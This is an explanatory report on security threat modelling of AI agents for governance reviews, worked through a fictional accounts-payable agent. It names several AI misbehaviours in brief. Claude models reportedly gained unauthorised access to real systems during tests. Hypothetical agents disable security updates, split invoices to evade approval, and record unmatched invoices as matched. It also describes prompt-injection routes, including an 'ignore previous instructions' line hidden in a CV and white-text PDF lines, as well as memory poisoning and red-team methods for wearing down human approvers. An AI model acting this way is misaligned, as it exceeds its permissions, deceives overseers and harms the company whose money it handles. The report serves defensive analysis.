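# Security threat modelling of AI agents in enterprise governance reviews

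## What an AI agent, a threat model and a governance review are

Threat modelling is the structured analysis of how a computer system could be harmed and what its owners will do about it. Security teams developed it for ordinary software and now apply it to AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools, to reach a goal. A company that deploys an agent gives it access to systems such as email, customer records or a bank account, where it acts without a person directing each step. The threat model informs a governance review, the formal process in which the organisation decides whether the agent may enter or stay in service, and on what conditions.

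### The parts of an agent

Most agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, the model can only produce text, so other software carries out the actions it requests. When the model writes a request to use a tool (any function that reads from or acts on another system), the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. That text begins with the developer's standing instructions. The agent works on material from mailboxes, databases and other data sources, uses memory to keep notes from one step or one day to the next, and logs in to other systems with credentials such as keys, passwords and access tokens.

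*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the loop that joins these parts. The system plans, selects a tool, runs it and updates its state, then repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

The rest of this report uses the same fictional example, an accounts-payable agent at a fictional company. Suppliers email their invoices to a shared inbox. The agent reads each message, matches the invoice to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price), edits the supplier's record if a detail has changed, and pays the invoice. It handles 400 invoices a day. It can pay up to $10,000 on an invoice without approval, and it queues anything larger for a clerk.

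| Tool | What the agent can do with it | Data within reach | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox reader | Open any message or attachment | Text and PDFs from outsiders | Access token for the mailbox |
| Purchase-order search | Look up orders and deliveries | Orders, prices, quantities | Service account in the accounting system |
| Supplier-record editor | Change names, contacts and bank details | All supplier records | The same service account |
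| Payment tool | Pay up to $10,000, queue larger sums | The company's bank account | Key for the bank's payment service |

The agent also has a page of rules from the finance department, and a memory in which it keeps notes on past invoices.

Suppose an invoice arrives from a paper supplier. The model requests the purchase order and finds that the totals match, but the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file. Nobody is watching at this point, and the model can either update the record and pay, or stop and check with someone.

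A chatbot built on the same model could read the same email and recommend the same payment, but a clerk would then review the recommendation and could reject a bad one before it reached the bank. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber security agencies, makes much the same distinction. It describes generative AI as producing content for people to use, and agentic AI as planning and acting without needing a person to step in.

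Agents are also harder to test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, partly because the model's output is somewhat random and partly because the agent's surroundings change. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of later behaviour for an agent than for a payroll program. Harm can also be delayed. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found a recurring gap between when an attacker plants something and when it takes effect, sometimes in a different component. For example, a sentence in a supplier's email could end up in the accounts-payable agent's notes and change how it treats an invoice three weeks later.

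A reviewer would mostly ask whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable, but has to ask what an agent can access, whose authority it uses, who else could steer it, and how quickly someone could stop it.

### The four questions of a threat model

Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm. Some security people also use the word for the attacker. A threat model answers four questions about a system: what the team is working on, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether the team has done a good job. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) dates the wording to between 2006 and 2014 and defends it almost word by word. Many teams start with "what are we building?" instead of "what are we working on?" Shostack objects that this invites them to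 analyse the whole system, including parts they finished long ago and can change only at great expense, instead of the part they are working on now.

That advice needs some care when applied to agents. A tool that reads an inbox is fairly harmless on its own, and so is a payment tool that only a careful clerk can use. But if one model can use both, a stranger's email can lead to a payment. A team that threat-models only the tool it added this month will miss this. Shostack acknowledges that some threats show up only when someone looks at the whole system, but he thinks that ever-larger views leave engineers with less that they can act on. For an agent, the smallest sensible unit to threat-model is probably the model together with everything it can call.

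Teams usually answer the opening question with a data-flow diagram. It shows outside people and systems, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and an arrow for everything that moves between them. The team draws trust boundaries across the arrows where data or control passes between parts that the company trusts to different degrees. On the accounts-payable diagram, one boundary lies where supplier emails enter the text that the model reads, since anyone with an email address can write to that inbox. Another lies between the model and its tools. This boundary is less intuitive because the company chose the model and wrote its instructions, but any text from the inbox may have shaped the model's output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output something else must check before any system acts on it.

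The diagram can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anyone reviewing the design on paper would have seen the boundary where it should be, so somebody has to test each boundary on the running system.

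Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five kinds of attacker: an outsider who talks to the agent, someone who controls content the agent will read, someone who tampers with a component, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. Things can also go wrong without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require reboots. An accounts-payable agent told to clear its queue by five o'clock might start approving poorly matched invoices. Methods such as STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, make the search for such problems more systematic.

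Then the team decides what to do about each threat. Shostack lists the options as mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer. The company could phone a supplier before new bank details take effect (mitigate), take the record editor away from the agent (eliminate), or insure itself against payment fraud (transfer). If it accepts the risk instead, someone should write down who accepted it and why.

The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram, whether the team found any threats, and whether anyone filed and then fixed the problems. Shostack now also uses it to ask whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems over the years. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* asks only for a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long run.

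### Prompt injection and what remains after the controls

Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, so that the model will follow it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025) describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. An attacker targeting the accounts-payable inbox might add a line in white type at the foot of a PDF, saying that the supplier has changed banks.

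David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote about prompt injection because security staff kept mistaking it for an old problem with a known fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's input apart so that the database can never run the input. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's rules, the supplier's email and the results of tools as one stream of tokens, and it only predicts the next one. Developers label passages by source and train models to respect the labels, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker more by how a passage sounds than by its label.

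Could better training close the gap? Not completely, as Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved for models that process instructions and data together. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the same token gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. "Pay" from the finance department and "pay" from a stranger are identical. Now suppose that some mechanism tries to tell trusted from untrusted text by these numbers, with both kinds equally common. The lowest error rate it can reach is

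½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie. It is 0 when nothing distinguishes them and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector still gets one item in twenty wrong, and the error falls to zero only if there is no overlap at all. The rest of the argument links this to behaviour. The model computes its choice of action from a weighted sum over everything it has read, untrusted text included, and because anyone can encode the same request in endless ways, training on a finite set of examples cannot guarantee the same response to all of them.

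The overlap that the proof relies on is certain for raw tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume that it persists deeper in the network, where each token's numbers reflect its context. They cite the continued success of attacks as support. Even if perfect prevention is impossible, most attacks may still fail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's August finding that about 0.05% of attacks typed directly to its model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, against an average of 3.77% when the attack was hidden in content that an agent was processing. OpenAI has since released newer models.

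A fraudster can email a supplier inbox every day at almost no cost. If each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success, independently of the others, thirty attempts would give a 68% chance of at least one success.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would leave agents vulnerable, because false data can do damage through a tool without instructing the model to do anything. For example, an agent might copy a fraudster's account number from an invoice into a payment tool, even though the invoice contains no hidden command.

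For these reasons, the important controls belong outside the model. The theorem of Pant and colleagues does not apply where separate software, beyond the model's control, authorises each tool call. To judge how strict that software should be, David C takes the worst case to be whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The usual rule is least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its current task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The accounts-payable agent also breaks it, because its purchase-order search needs only read access but runs on an account that can also rewrite supplier records.

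David C passes on a stricter version, from an exchange on X between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from some party has its privileges reduced to those of that party. A stranger who emails the company cannot edit supplier records or send payments, so under this rule the agent cannot do so either while it has the stranger's email in its context. That rules out the project as designed. A workable version would split the job. One model would read the email and fill in a form with the supplier, order number and amount. Ordinary code with no access to the email would then check the form against the purchase order and pay the account already on file. A person would handle changes of bank details.

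Some risk remains even after this, since a hijacked reader can still fill in the form wrongly. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the planned controls are in place. David C wants risk owners to know that prompt injection will always be part of it, and adds that if the residual risk is unacceptable for a system, that system may be a poor use of an LLM. Residual risk is hard to estimate. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 explicit links in the literature between an attack and a safeguard against it, but researchers had directly tested the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of them. Whether the company can tolerate the residual risk depends on its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that its board has said it will accept.

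### The governance review

Companies differ in who takes part in the review. For the accounts-payable agent, the system's owner would be the head of accounts payable, who wants the agent and will answer for what it does. Security brings the threat model, ideally written with the engineers. Legal works out who bears the loss if the agent pays a fraudster, and what privacy law requires for the supplier data. The risk team compares the residual risk with the board's risk appetite. Internal audit checks that the others did what they said they did, and usually stays out of the decision so that it can criticise it later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to define in policy who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risk, but they do not prescribe who should sit on the review panel.

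The review starts at intake, when someone proposes the agent and describes what it will do and which data and how much money it will handle. Some proposals should be rejected at this stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and changing bank details and sending money seem to be neither. A company that took the advice literally would limit the agent to matching invoices and leave payment to a clerk. A company that lets the agent do more should record its reasons.

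The panel holds its next review at the design stage, when changes are still easy to make. Shostack observes that a team that discovers a risk late has fewer choices and more arguments. *Getting Started*, the Norwegian energy company Equinor's guidance for its own developers, recommends threat modelling "early and often". The panel meets again just before launch, when it has test results, and asks whether the engineers built what the diagram shows.

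After launch, the organisation has to reopen the review when something changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent similar to the accounts-payable one. Its owners give it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluate those permissions only at first deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits all the agent's privileges, and approves payments without setting off an alert. A new model version, a new tool or a wider permission is an obvious reason to reopen the review. Growing reliance by other systems is an equally good reason, but it is much easier to miss because nobody has changed the agent itself.

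The panel can approve the proposal, refuse it or send it back. Approval with conditions is often the sensible choice. The same guidance recommends phased deployment, in which access and autonomy grow as evidence comes in and shrink again after failures. The accounts-payable agent might spend its first month only proposing payments, then make payments of up to $500, and later up to $10,000 once its error rate is low enough. The panel can also withdraw its approval, provided someone can still switch the agent off.

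A governance review differs from the exercises that supply its evidence because it produces a decision that a named person answers for. In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into the system and report how they got in. They might find the mailbox token unprotected on a server, but they are not asked to say whether an agent should be able to change bank details at all. *Threat Modeling*, an introduction on Shostack's website, makes a related complaint that such tests and compliance work turn up "random" issues, whereas an analysis that starts from the architecture can go to the most important systems first. A model evaluation measures how a model behaves under test conditions. OpenAI's 3.77% is one such result, and it does not measure what one success would cost a particular company. A compliance checklist establishes that there is, for example, a log, an owner and a retention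 period for records, but the accounts-payable agent could have all of these and still send $10,000 to a stranger.

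## How a threat model of an agent is built

The four questions do not include a method for finding the answers, but teams usually work in a set order. They settle the scope, draw a diagram, mark the trust boundaries and name the attackers and accidents that matter. They then collect threats, join them into attack paths, and choose and test controls. Several published methods help with the middle stages, but they overlap a good deal, so a team does not need all of them.

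### Scope, diagram and trust boundaries

In *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft advises teams to begin with the things they want to protect and to decide early what the system must never do. For the accounts-payable agent, the assets would include the money in the bank account, the accuracy of the supplier records, and the prices agreed with each supplier. One rule could be that the agent never pays into an account that nobody at the company has confirmed.

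The next step is to list everything the model can read or call. This includes the four tools and their credentials, the memory, the finance department's rules and the version of the model. It also includes the tool descriptions, short texts that tell the model what each tool does, which are easier to forget. Anyone who can edit a description can give the agent instructions, even though it looks like documentation. Microsoft, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), recommends treating these descriptions as code, with fixed versions and an alert when one changes. Many companies get tools from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and Microsoft reports 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.

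The diagram of the accounts-payable agent has suppliers, clerks and the bank around the outside, the model and its tools in the middle, and three stores of data: the mailbox, the accounting system and the agent's memory. These flows join them:

1. A supplier emails the shared inbox, and the inbox reader copies the message and its attachments into the text the model reads.
2. The finance department's rules and the agent's own notes go into the same text.
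3. The model sends search terms to the accounting system and gets back orders and prices.
4. The model sends new names or bank details to the record editor, which writes them to the supplier records.
5. The model sends a supplier, an amount and a reference line to the payment tool. Sums up to $10,000 go to the bank. Larger ones go to a clerk's queue, with a summary that the model wrote.
6. The model writes notes to its memory.

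The diagram needs trust boundaries at the supplier's email and between the model and its tools, as well as three that are less obvious. One is at the agent's notes, which may contain text from outsiders' earlier emails even though they look internal. Another is at the accounting system, because suppliers provided some of the names and descriptions in it, although the company owns the system. The third is between the model and the clerk who approves a $14,000 payment. The clerk relies on the model's summary, so anyone who has manipulated the model also controls what the clerk sees. Microsoft recommends building such summaries from the tool call itself instead of from the agent's description of it.

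### Attackers and accidents

Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, warns that if a workshop starts from a vague threat such as "attacker compromises the agent", people end up listing every control they have heard of. Schneider, a consultant who sells threat modelling assessments, has teams write down the attacker's aim in the format product teams use for new features. For the accounts-payable agent, it might read: "As a fraudster posing as a paper supplier, I want the agent to save my bank account in the supplier's record, so that the next payments come to me."

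He also has teams treat the agent itself as a possible threat, since it can malfunction on its own or be hijacked. In his experience, teams forget about hijacking. A hijacked agent may do exactly what its designers built it to do, but on an attacker's behalf.

*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), from the security firm Bishop Fox, also covers honest mistakes and other companies' software. In its example, an agent books the cheapest flights for a company's staff. An employee types a date with the day first, and the agent reads it with the month first. An airline moves part of its fare into extra fees so that its ticket looks cheapest to the agent. Similarly, a supplier could word an invoice so that the accounts-payable agent misses an extra handling charge when it matches the invoice against the purchase order.

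### Six kinds of threat: STRIDE

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in the 1990s. *The Threats To Our Products*, an internal memo, recommended that all of the company's product teams use it at the design stage. A team asks whether each kind of threat could occur at each element of the diagram. The meanings below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*.

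| Kind of threat | Meaning | Example at the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A fraudster writes from an address one letter away from a real supplier's |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | A hidden line in a PDF leads the agent to overwrite a supplier's bank details |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | The log shows only a shared service account, so nobody can prove which program changed a record |
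| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | The agent copies a competitor's price into the reference line of a payment |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | A flood of junk invoices delays real ones past their due dates |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | A stranger who can only send email gets a supplier record changed, because the agent does it for them |

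STRIDE alone may be enough for a simple agent. In the most basic version of Bishop Fox's booking system, the agent only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database. Replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, so Bishop Fox uses only STRIDE. It turns to a newer method, MAESTRO, once the agent can also reach outside vendors and the company's approval system.

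### Catalogues of agent threats

STRIDE's categories are so general that a team has to know how agents fail before it can use them. Newer catalogues describe some of these failures.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers, each with its own list of typical threats:

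1. **Foundation models:** the language model, which could have a backdoor from its training.
2. **Data operations:** the mailbox, supplier records and memory, where an attacker could plant false data.
3. **Agent frameworks:** the software that runs the agent's loop, and the libraries it uses.
4. **Deployment and infrastructure:** the servers, including wherever the key to the bank's payment service sits.
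5. **Evaluation and observability:** the tests and logs, which an attacker might falsify.
6. **Security and compliance:** the controls that run through all the other layers.
7. **Agent ecosystem:** the users, business applications and other agents around this one. Huang places tool misuse here.

After working through each layer, the team looks for threats that cross them. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a server, uses it to plant bad data in the agent's store, and corrupts the model's next update. The layers are most useful as a check on coverage, since a team preoccupied with prompt injection could easily forget to ask who can edit the logs. The labels are imprecise. Bishop Fox files an agent's excessive permissions under security and compliance in one example and under deployment and infrastructure in the next. This does little harm if the team finds the problem, but it makes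 two teams' counts of threats per layer hard to compare.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common flaws in web software, instead picks out the most serious risks. Its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released on 9 December 2025, had more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the work, present the entries as a response to incidents and name a specific case for six of the ten. A companion taxonomy, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, covers more threats and pairs them with countermeasures.

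Most of the ten involve four concerns. Tool abuse means using an agent's legitimate tools for a harmful purpose that its owner did not authorise. Excessive agency means an agent has more functions, permissions or freedom to act without approval than its task requires. A non-human identity is an account, key, token or certificate that software uses to authenticate itself to other systems. An autonomous loop is the cycle in which an agent plans, acts, reads the result and continues without a person starting each step.

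| OWASP entry | What it could look like at the accounts-payable agent | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A supplier's email replaces the agent's task with the fraudster's | Tool abuse |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent splits a $30,000 invoice into four payments, so that none needs approval | Tool abuse |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | A thief uses the agent's leaked bank key from another computer | Non-human identity |
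| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An update to the inbox reader has hidden instructions in its description | Tool abuse |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | A spreadsheet tool that the agent never needed runs a macro attached to an invoice | Excessive agency |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A false note about a supplier's bank affects payments for weeks | Autonomous loops |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A program posing as the purchasing department's agent confirms a fake delivery | Non-human identity |
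| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong exchange rate runs through 400 invoices before anyone looks | Autonomous loops |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A clerk approves a bad payment because the agent's explanation sounds convincing | Excessive agency |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent pays invoices it could not match and records them as matched | Autonomous loops |

Some entries could go in more than one place. Human-agent trust exploitation belongs with excessive agency because, if clerks approve everything, the agent can act about as freely as it could with no approval step.

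MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that it covers tactics (the attacker's aim at each stage), techniques (the ways of achieving it) and countermeasures, and that MITRE now updates it monthly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies in September 2025, and EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, has since counted 57.

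Only some of the techniques in ATLAS come from observed attacks. MITRE rates each technique by the evidence behind it, and a "feasible" rating means that someone has shown it to work in a research or academic setting. A reviewer who is short of time can filter by rating and start with the better-established techniques.

ATLAS can also show where to put a control. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one should disrupt several attacks. For the accounts-payable agent, changing a stored bank account is probably a chokepoint.

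### Attack paths and attack trees

A list of separate threats does not show how they combine. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to test them, spent twelve months on agents already in use. Microsoft reports that human approval was the control the team beat most consistently. Sometimes the testers wore people down with requests. In other cases they escalated in small steps, none of which clearly needed review, although the combined result did. Several attacks began with outside content and ended in stolen data or access to further systems, with no human involved after someone started the agent.

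Security teams use attack trees to analyse such sequences. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the branches beneath it are the steps that lead there. At some points the attacker needs every branch, and at others any one will do. A small tree for the accounts-payable agent might look like this:

- **Goal: the company pays a fraudster (needs all three)**
  - The fraudster's email reaches the agent
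  - The fraudster's account number gets into a supplier's record (any one is enough)
    - A hidden instruction in a PDF leads the model to change the record
    - A false note in the agent's memory reports a change of bank
    - An ordinary-looking invoice shows the new number, and the model updates the record to match
  - The agent pays up to $10,000 without involving a person

The tree makes it easier to compare controls. A filter that catches hidden instructions blocks only one of the three ways into the supplier's record, while taking the record editor away from the agent blocks all three. Schneider wants at least two independent controls on every high-priority step, so that one failure does not open the path. He also cites Broccia and colleagues (2024), who found that practitioners understood attack trees and considered them useful. That finding is about acceptance, and a tree that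 is easy to understand can still omit an important attack.

### Unsafe control actions: STPA-Sec

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal, so it is a poor way to find harm that nobody intended. To find such harm, safety engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields have used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It rests on the idea, set out in Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, that an accident can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. STPA-Sec extends the method to security by including deliberate causes.

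*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the underlying model, in which a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about its state. A control action is unsafe if it could lead to a hazard in the circumstances in which the controller gives it. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides the analysis into five steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, work out why they might occur, and derive requirements that prevent them.

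For the accounts-payable agent, the loss would be money sent to the wrong party, and the hazard would be that the agent can pay into an account nobody has confirmed. The model is the controller, and "pay this invoice" is a control action. This action is unsafe if the model issues it after a supplier's bank details have changed but before anyone has phoned the supplier to confirm them.

The model might pay the wrong account partly because of the feedback it receives. The payment tool reports "accepted" once the bank takes the order, which doesn't confirm that the supplier was paid. The company learns that the money never arrived when the supplier complains, perhaps a month later. A suitable requirement would be for the payment tool to block payments to any account whose details have changed since someone last confirmed them. This works equally well against fraud, model errors and clerks' typing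 errors, so the team does not have to predict which will occur.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In their example, a user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease overlaps with a work meeting. Without any attack or tool failure, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the colleagues concerned.

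To anticipate such problems, they listed everyone the agent affects, what each person values, and how the agent could damage it. The user values privacy, so they derived a rule that no email may contain event details that its recipient should not see. The colleagues value prompt notice, so every change to an event must trigger an email to each attendee. Software outside the model would then block some sequences of tool calls, require others, allow others automatically, and ask the user about doubtful cases.

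Doshi and colleagues checked these rules on a formal model of the system, using a program that tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks in the model until the rules were added, after which it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is a stronger result than a batch of passed tests, but it applies to a simplified model of an agent. The result also depends on correct labels showing which data is private, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

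### Controls and tests

Once the team has rated the threats, it assigns controls to the attack paths that matter most. Schneider then challenges each control by asking what happens if someone bypasses it, misconfigures it, or knows about it and adapts. Suppose the company stores a digital fingerprint of each tool's description and blocks any tool whose description changes. An attacker who changes what the tool does but not its description gets past this check, so the company would also have to limit which data and networks the tool can reach.

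He also looks for sessions in which an agent can see private data, read material from untrusted sources and send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can leak data even if each of its controls is good. The accounts-payable agent cannot send email, but it can send information out through the reference line on a payment, which suppliers can read. If ordinary code filled that line with the invoice number, the agent could not use it to leak data.

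Some companies choose controls from a standard instead. One such standard is AIUC-1, which auditors use to certify AI agents. In May 2026 OWASP published a table linking its ten risks to AIUC-1's requirements, but cautioned that a link shows "relevance, not sufficiency". Schneider found that the July 2026 version of AIUC-1 still didn't require a kill switch to stop a compromised agent, so a company that took its controls only from the standard could pass the audit without one.

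Each important attack path should become a test of the running system. The team could send a copy of the accounts-payable agent an invoice with new bank details, then check whether the payment stops and whether the clerk sees the real account number. It could also put two hundred routine, correct requests in the clerk's queue, followed by a bad one, to see whether the clerk catches it. Testing the model alone would not reveal failures like these, and Microsoft makes the same point about the multi-step attacks its testers found.

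Test results should be used to update the threat model. Microsoft based its first catalogue of agent failures, in April 2025, largely on interviews and early experience. A year of testing confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others, and Microsoft then added seven kinds of failure to the catalogue. One is the gradual contamination of a long session, in which early false information biases later decisions without triggering a control at any single step. Detecting this requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems Microsoft tested could not do.

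### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners draw on several of these methods in their May 2026 guidance. The six agencies come from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They divide the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario.

Privilege risks come from the access an agent holds, as with the over-trusted procurement agent. Design and configuration risks come from how people set the system up. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent relies on permission checks made when it started. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can use those old approvals to reach customer accounts, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

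Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in ways its owners did not expect. For example, a malicious insider might ask an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent would do both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. A small flaw can lead several agents to keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents may then invent results that others accept as true. Accountability risks concern whether an error can be traced afterwards. If several agents jointly make a wrong decision about a payment, their scattered logs may not show which one caused the error.

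The agencies recommend using up-to-date catalogues for threat modelling, and name OWASP's catalogue and ATLAS. They add that ATLAS and OWASP's separate list for language models concentrate on flaws in the models, and so may miss attacks unique to agents. They also recommend STPA and STPA-Sec for analysing a system, and a related method, CAST, for finding the causes of an incident.

### Whether agents need a method of their own

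Several security specialists argue that the older methods cannot cope with agents. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. STRIDE depends on trust boundaries that stay in place.
2. An agent's trust boundaries move with what it reads.
3. A review that goes component by component therefore misses attacks that take several steps.
4. Agents therefore need a new method.

The claim about fixed boundaries applies more to how people use STRIDE than to STRIDE itself. A post for the Cloud Security Alliance describes the usual practice, which is to break the system into components, find the trust boundaries, and apply STRIDE at each one. Bishop Fox objects that an agent has no fixed role in such a diagram, because it can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. But STRIDE is only a list of six kinds of threat, so a team can still draw the agent in more than one role.

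The claim that the boundaries move is harder to dispute. Before the accounts-payable agent opens an email from a stranger, it has read mostly the company's own text. Afterwards, its requests deserve no more trust than the stranger does. A team can handle this by treating the model's output as untrusted from the start. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations already treat their own agents as insider threats when they begin a threat model. This approach works less well for agents that, unlike the accounts-payable agent, can find new tools or start other agents while they run, because the diagram will not include those tools and agents.

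Schneider argues that reviews by component miss multi-step attacks. His example is EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft Copilot that attackers could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. He imagines a review in which the email intake, the document search, the model and the tools each pass, although together they let an attacker extract data. This hypothetical review is rather lenient. The document search passes because the system places "no direct trust in retrieved content", but the retrieved text still influences what the model does next, and a careful reviewer would have asked about that. In describing its own method, Microsoft tells teams to examine each element's interactions as well as the element itself.

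Schneider himself says that STRIDE reveals the problem if a team applies it to the whole attack path. Microsoft's year of testing gives better evidence that multi-step attacks matter and are hard to spot by examining each step separately. That is a good reason to analyse whole paths, but teams can already do this with attack trees, which are much older than agents built on language models.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) propose a framework, ATFAA, that sorts nine threats into five groups. They argue that most existing frameworks treat an agent as a conventional application with a language model inside, and so neglect its reasoning and long-term memory. Their list could well prompt a team to consider threats that STRIDE alone would not suggest, such as an attacker gradually poisoning an agent's memory. But they also assign their threats to STRIDE categories, which suggests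 that STRIDE can still classify them. They describe the framework as mainly theoretical. Seven practitioners and researchers reviewed it, but nobody had tested it extensively against live systems.

Others would keep more of the existing methods. Another post for the Cloud Security Alliance adapts STRIDE to agents instead of replacing it. A post on Shostack + Friends, the blog of Adam Shostack's company, argues that the four questions work for any software, including AI. Both sides have commercial interests, since Huang, Schneider and Bishop Fox sell security services and Shostack's company sells threat modelling training.

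The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" for agents. They recommend analysing the whole system with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that predates today's agents. They also want organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks, reasoning that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. These recommendations are compatible because analysing the whole system does not require a separate discipline.

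Bishop Fox's booking example suggests a simple test for a particular agent, which is to ask whether the threats would change if an ordinary program took its place. If they would not, a diagram and STRIDE are probably enough. An ordinary invoice program would ignore a line of white text at the foot of a PDF, but the accounts-payable agent might obey it, save it to memory, and act on it weeks later with access to the company's bank account. Its reviewers should therefore also trace attack paths, using a catalogue of known agent failures to find steps they might otherwise miss.

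## Tool abuse

Tool abuse occurs when an agent causes unauthorised harm with tools that work as designed and that it has permission to call. For example, if an accounts-payable agent sends $9,000 to a fraudster, the bank sees an ordinary payment made with a valid key.

The same $9,000 could go missing in other ways, and a review should distinguish them because they need different fixes. Prompt injection is one cause of tool abuse, but an employee can also ask an agent for something the employee has no right to. A software flaw in the tool is a separate problem. If the payment tool misread a decimal comma and sent $9,000 instead of $9.00, the programmers would have to fix the tool, and a more careful model would not help. Such flaws are common enough that a review should look for them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks, and every flaw let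 an attacker run their own code.

The agent can also make a mistake, such as confusing two suppliers with similar names. Truong-Le and colleagues leave ordinary model errors out of their review of attacks and separate prompt injection from attacks that manipulate a tool's interface. Prompt injection appears in the most papers, but attacks on tools and actions make up the largest share of the 284 attacks they catalogued.

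Some cases of tool abuse are hard to classify. An agent that splits a $30,000 invoice into four payments might be following a fraudster's instructions or taking a shortcut to clear its queue, and the payment log would look the same either way. A daily limit per supplier would stop both, so the team can add the limit before it knows the cause.

### From an email to a payment

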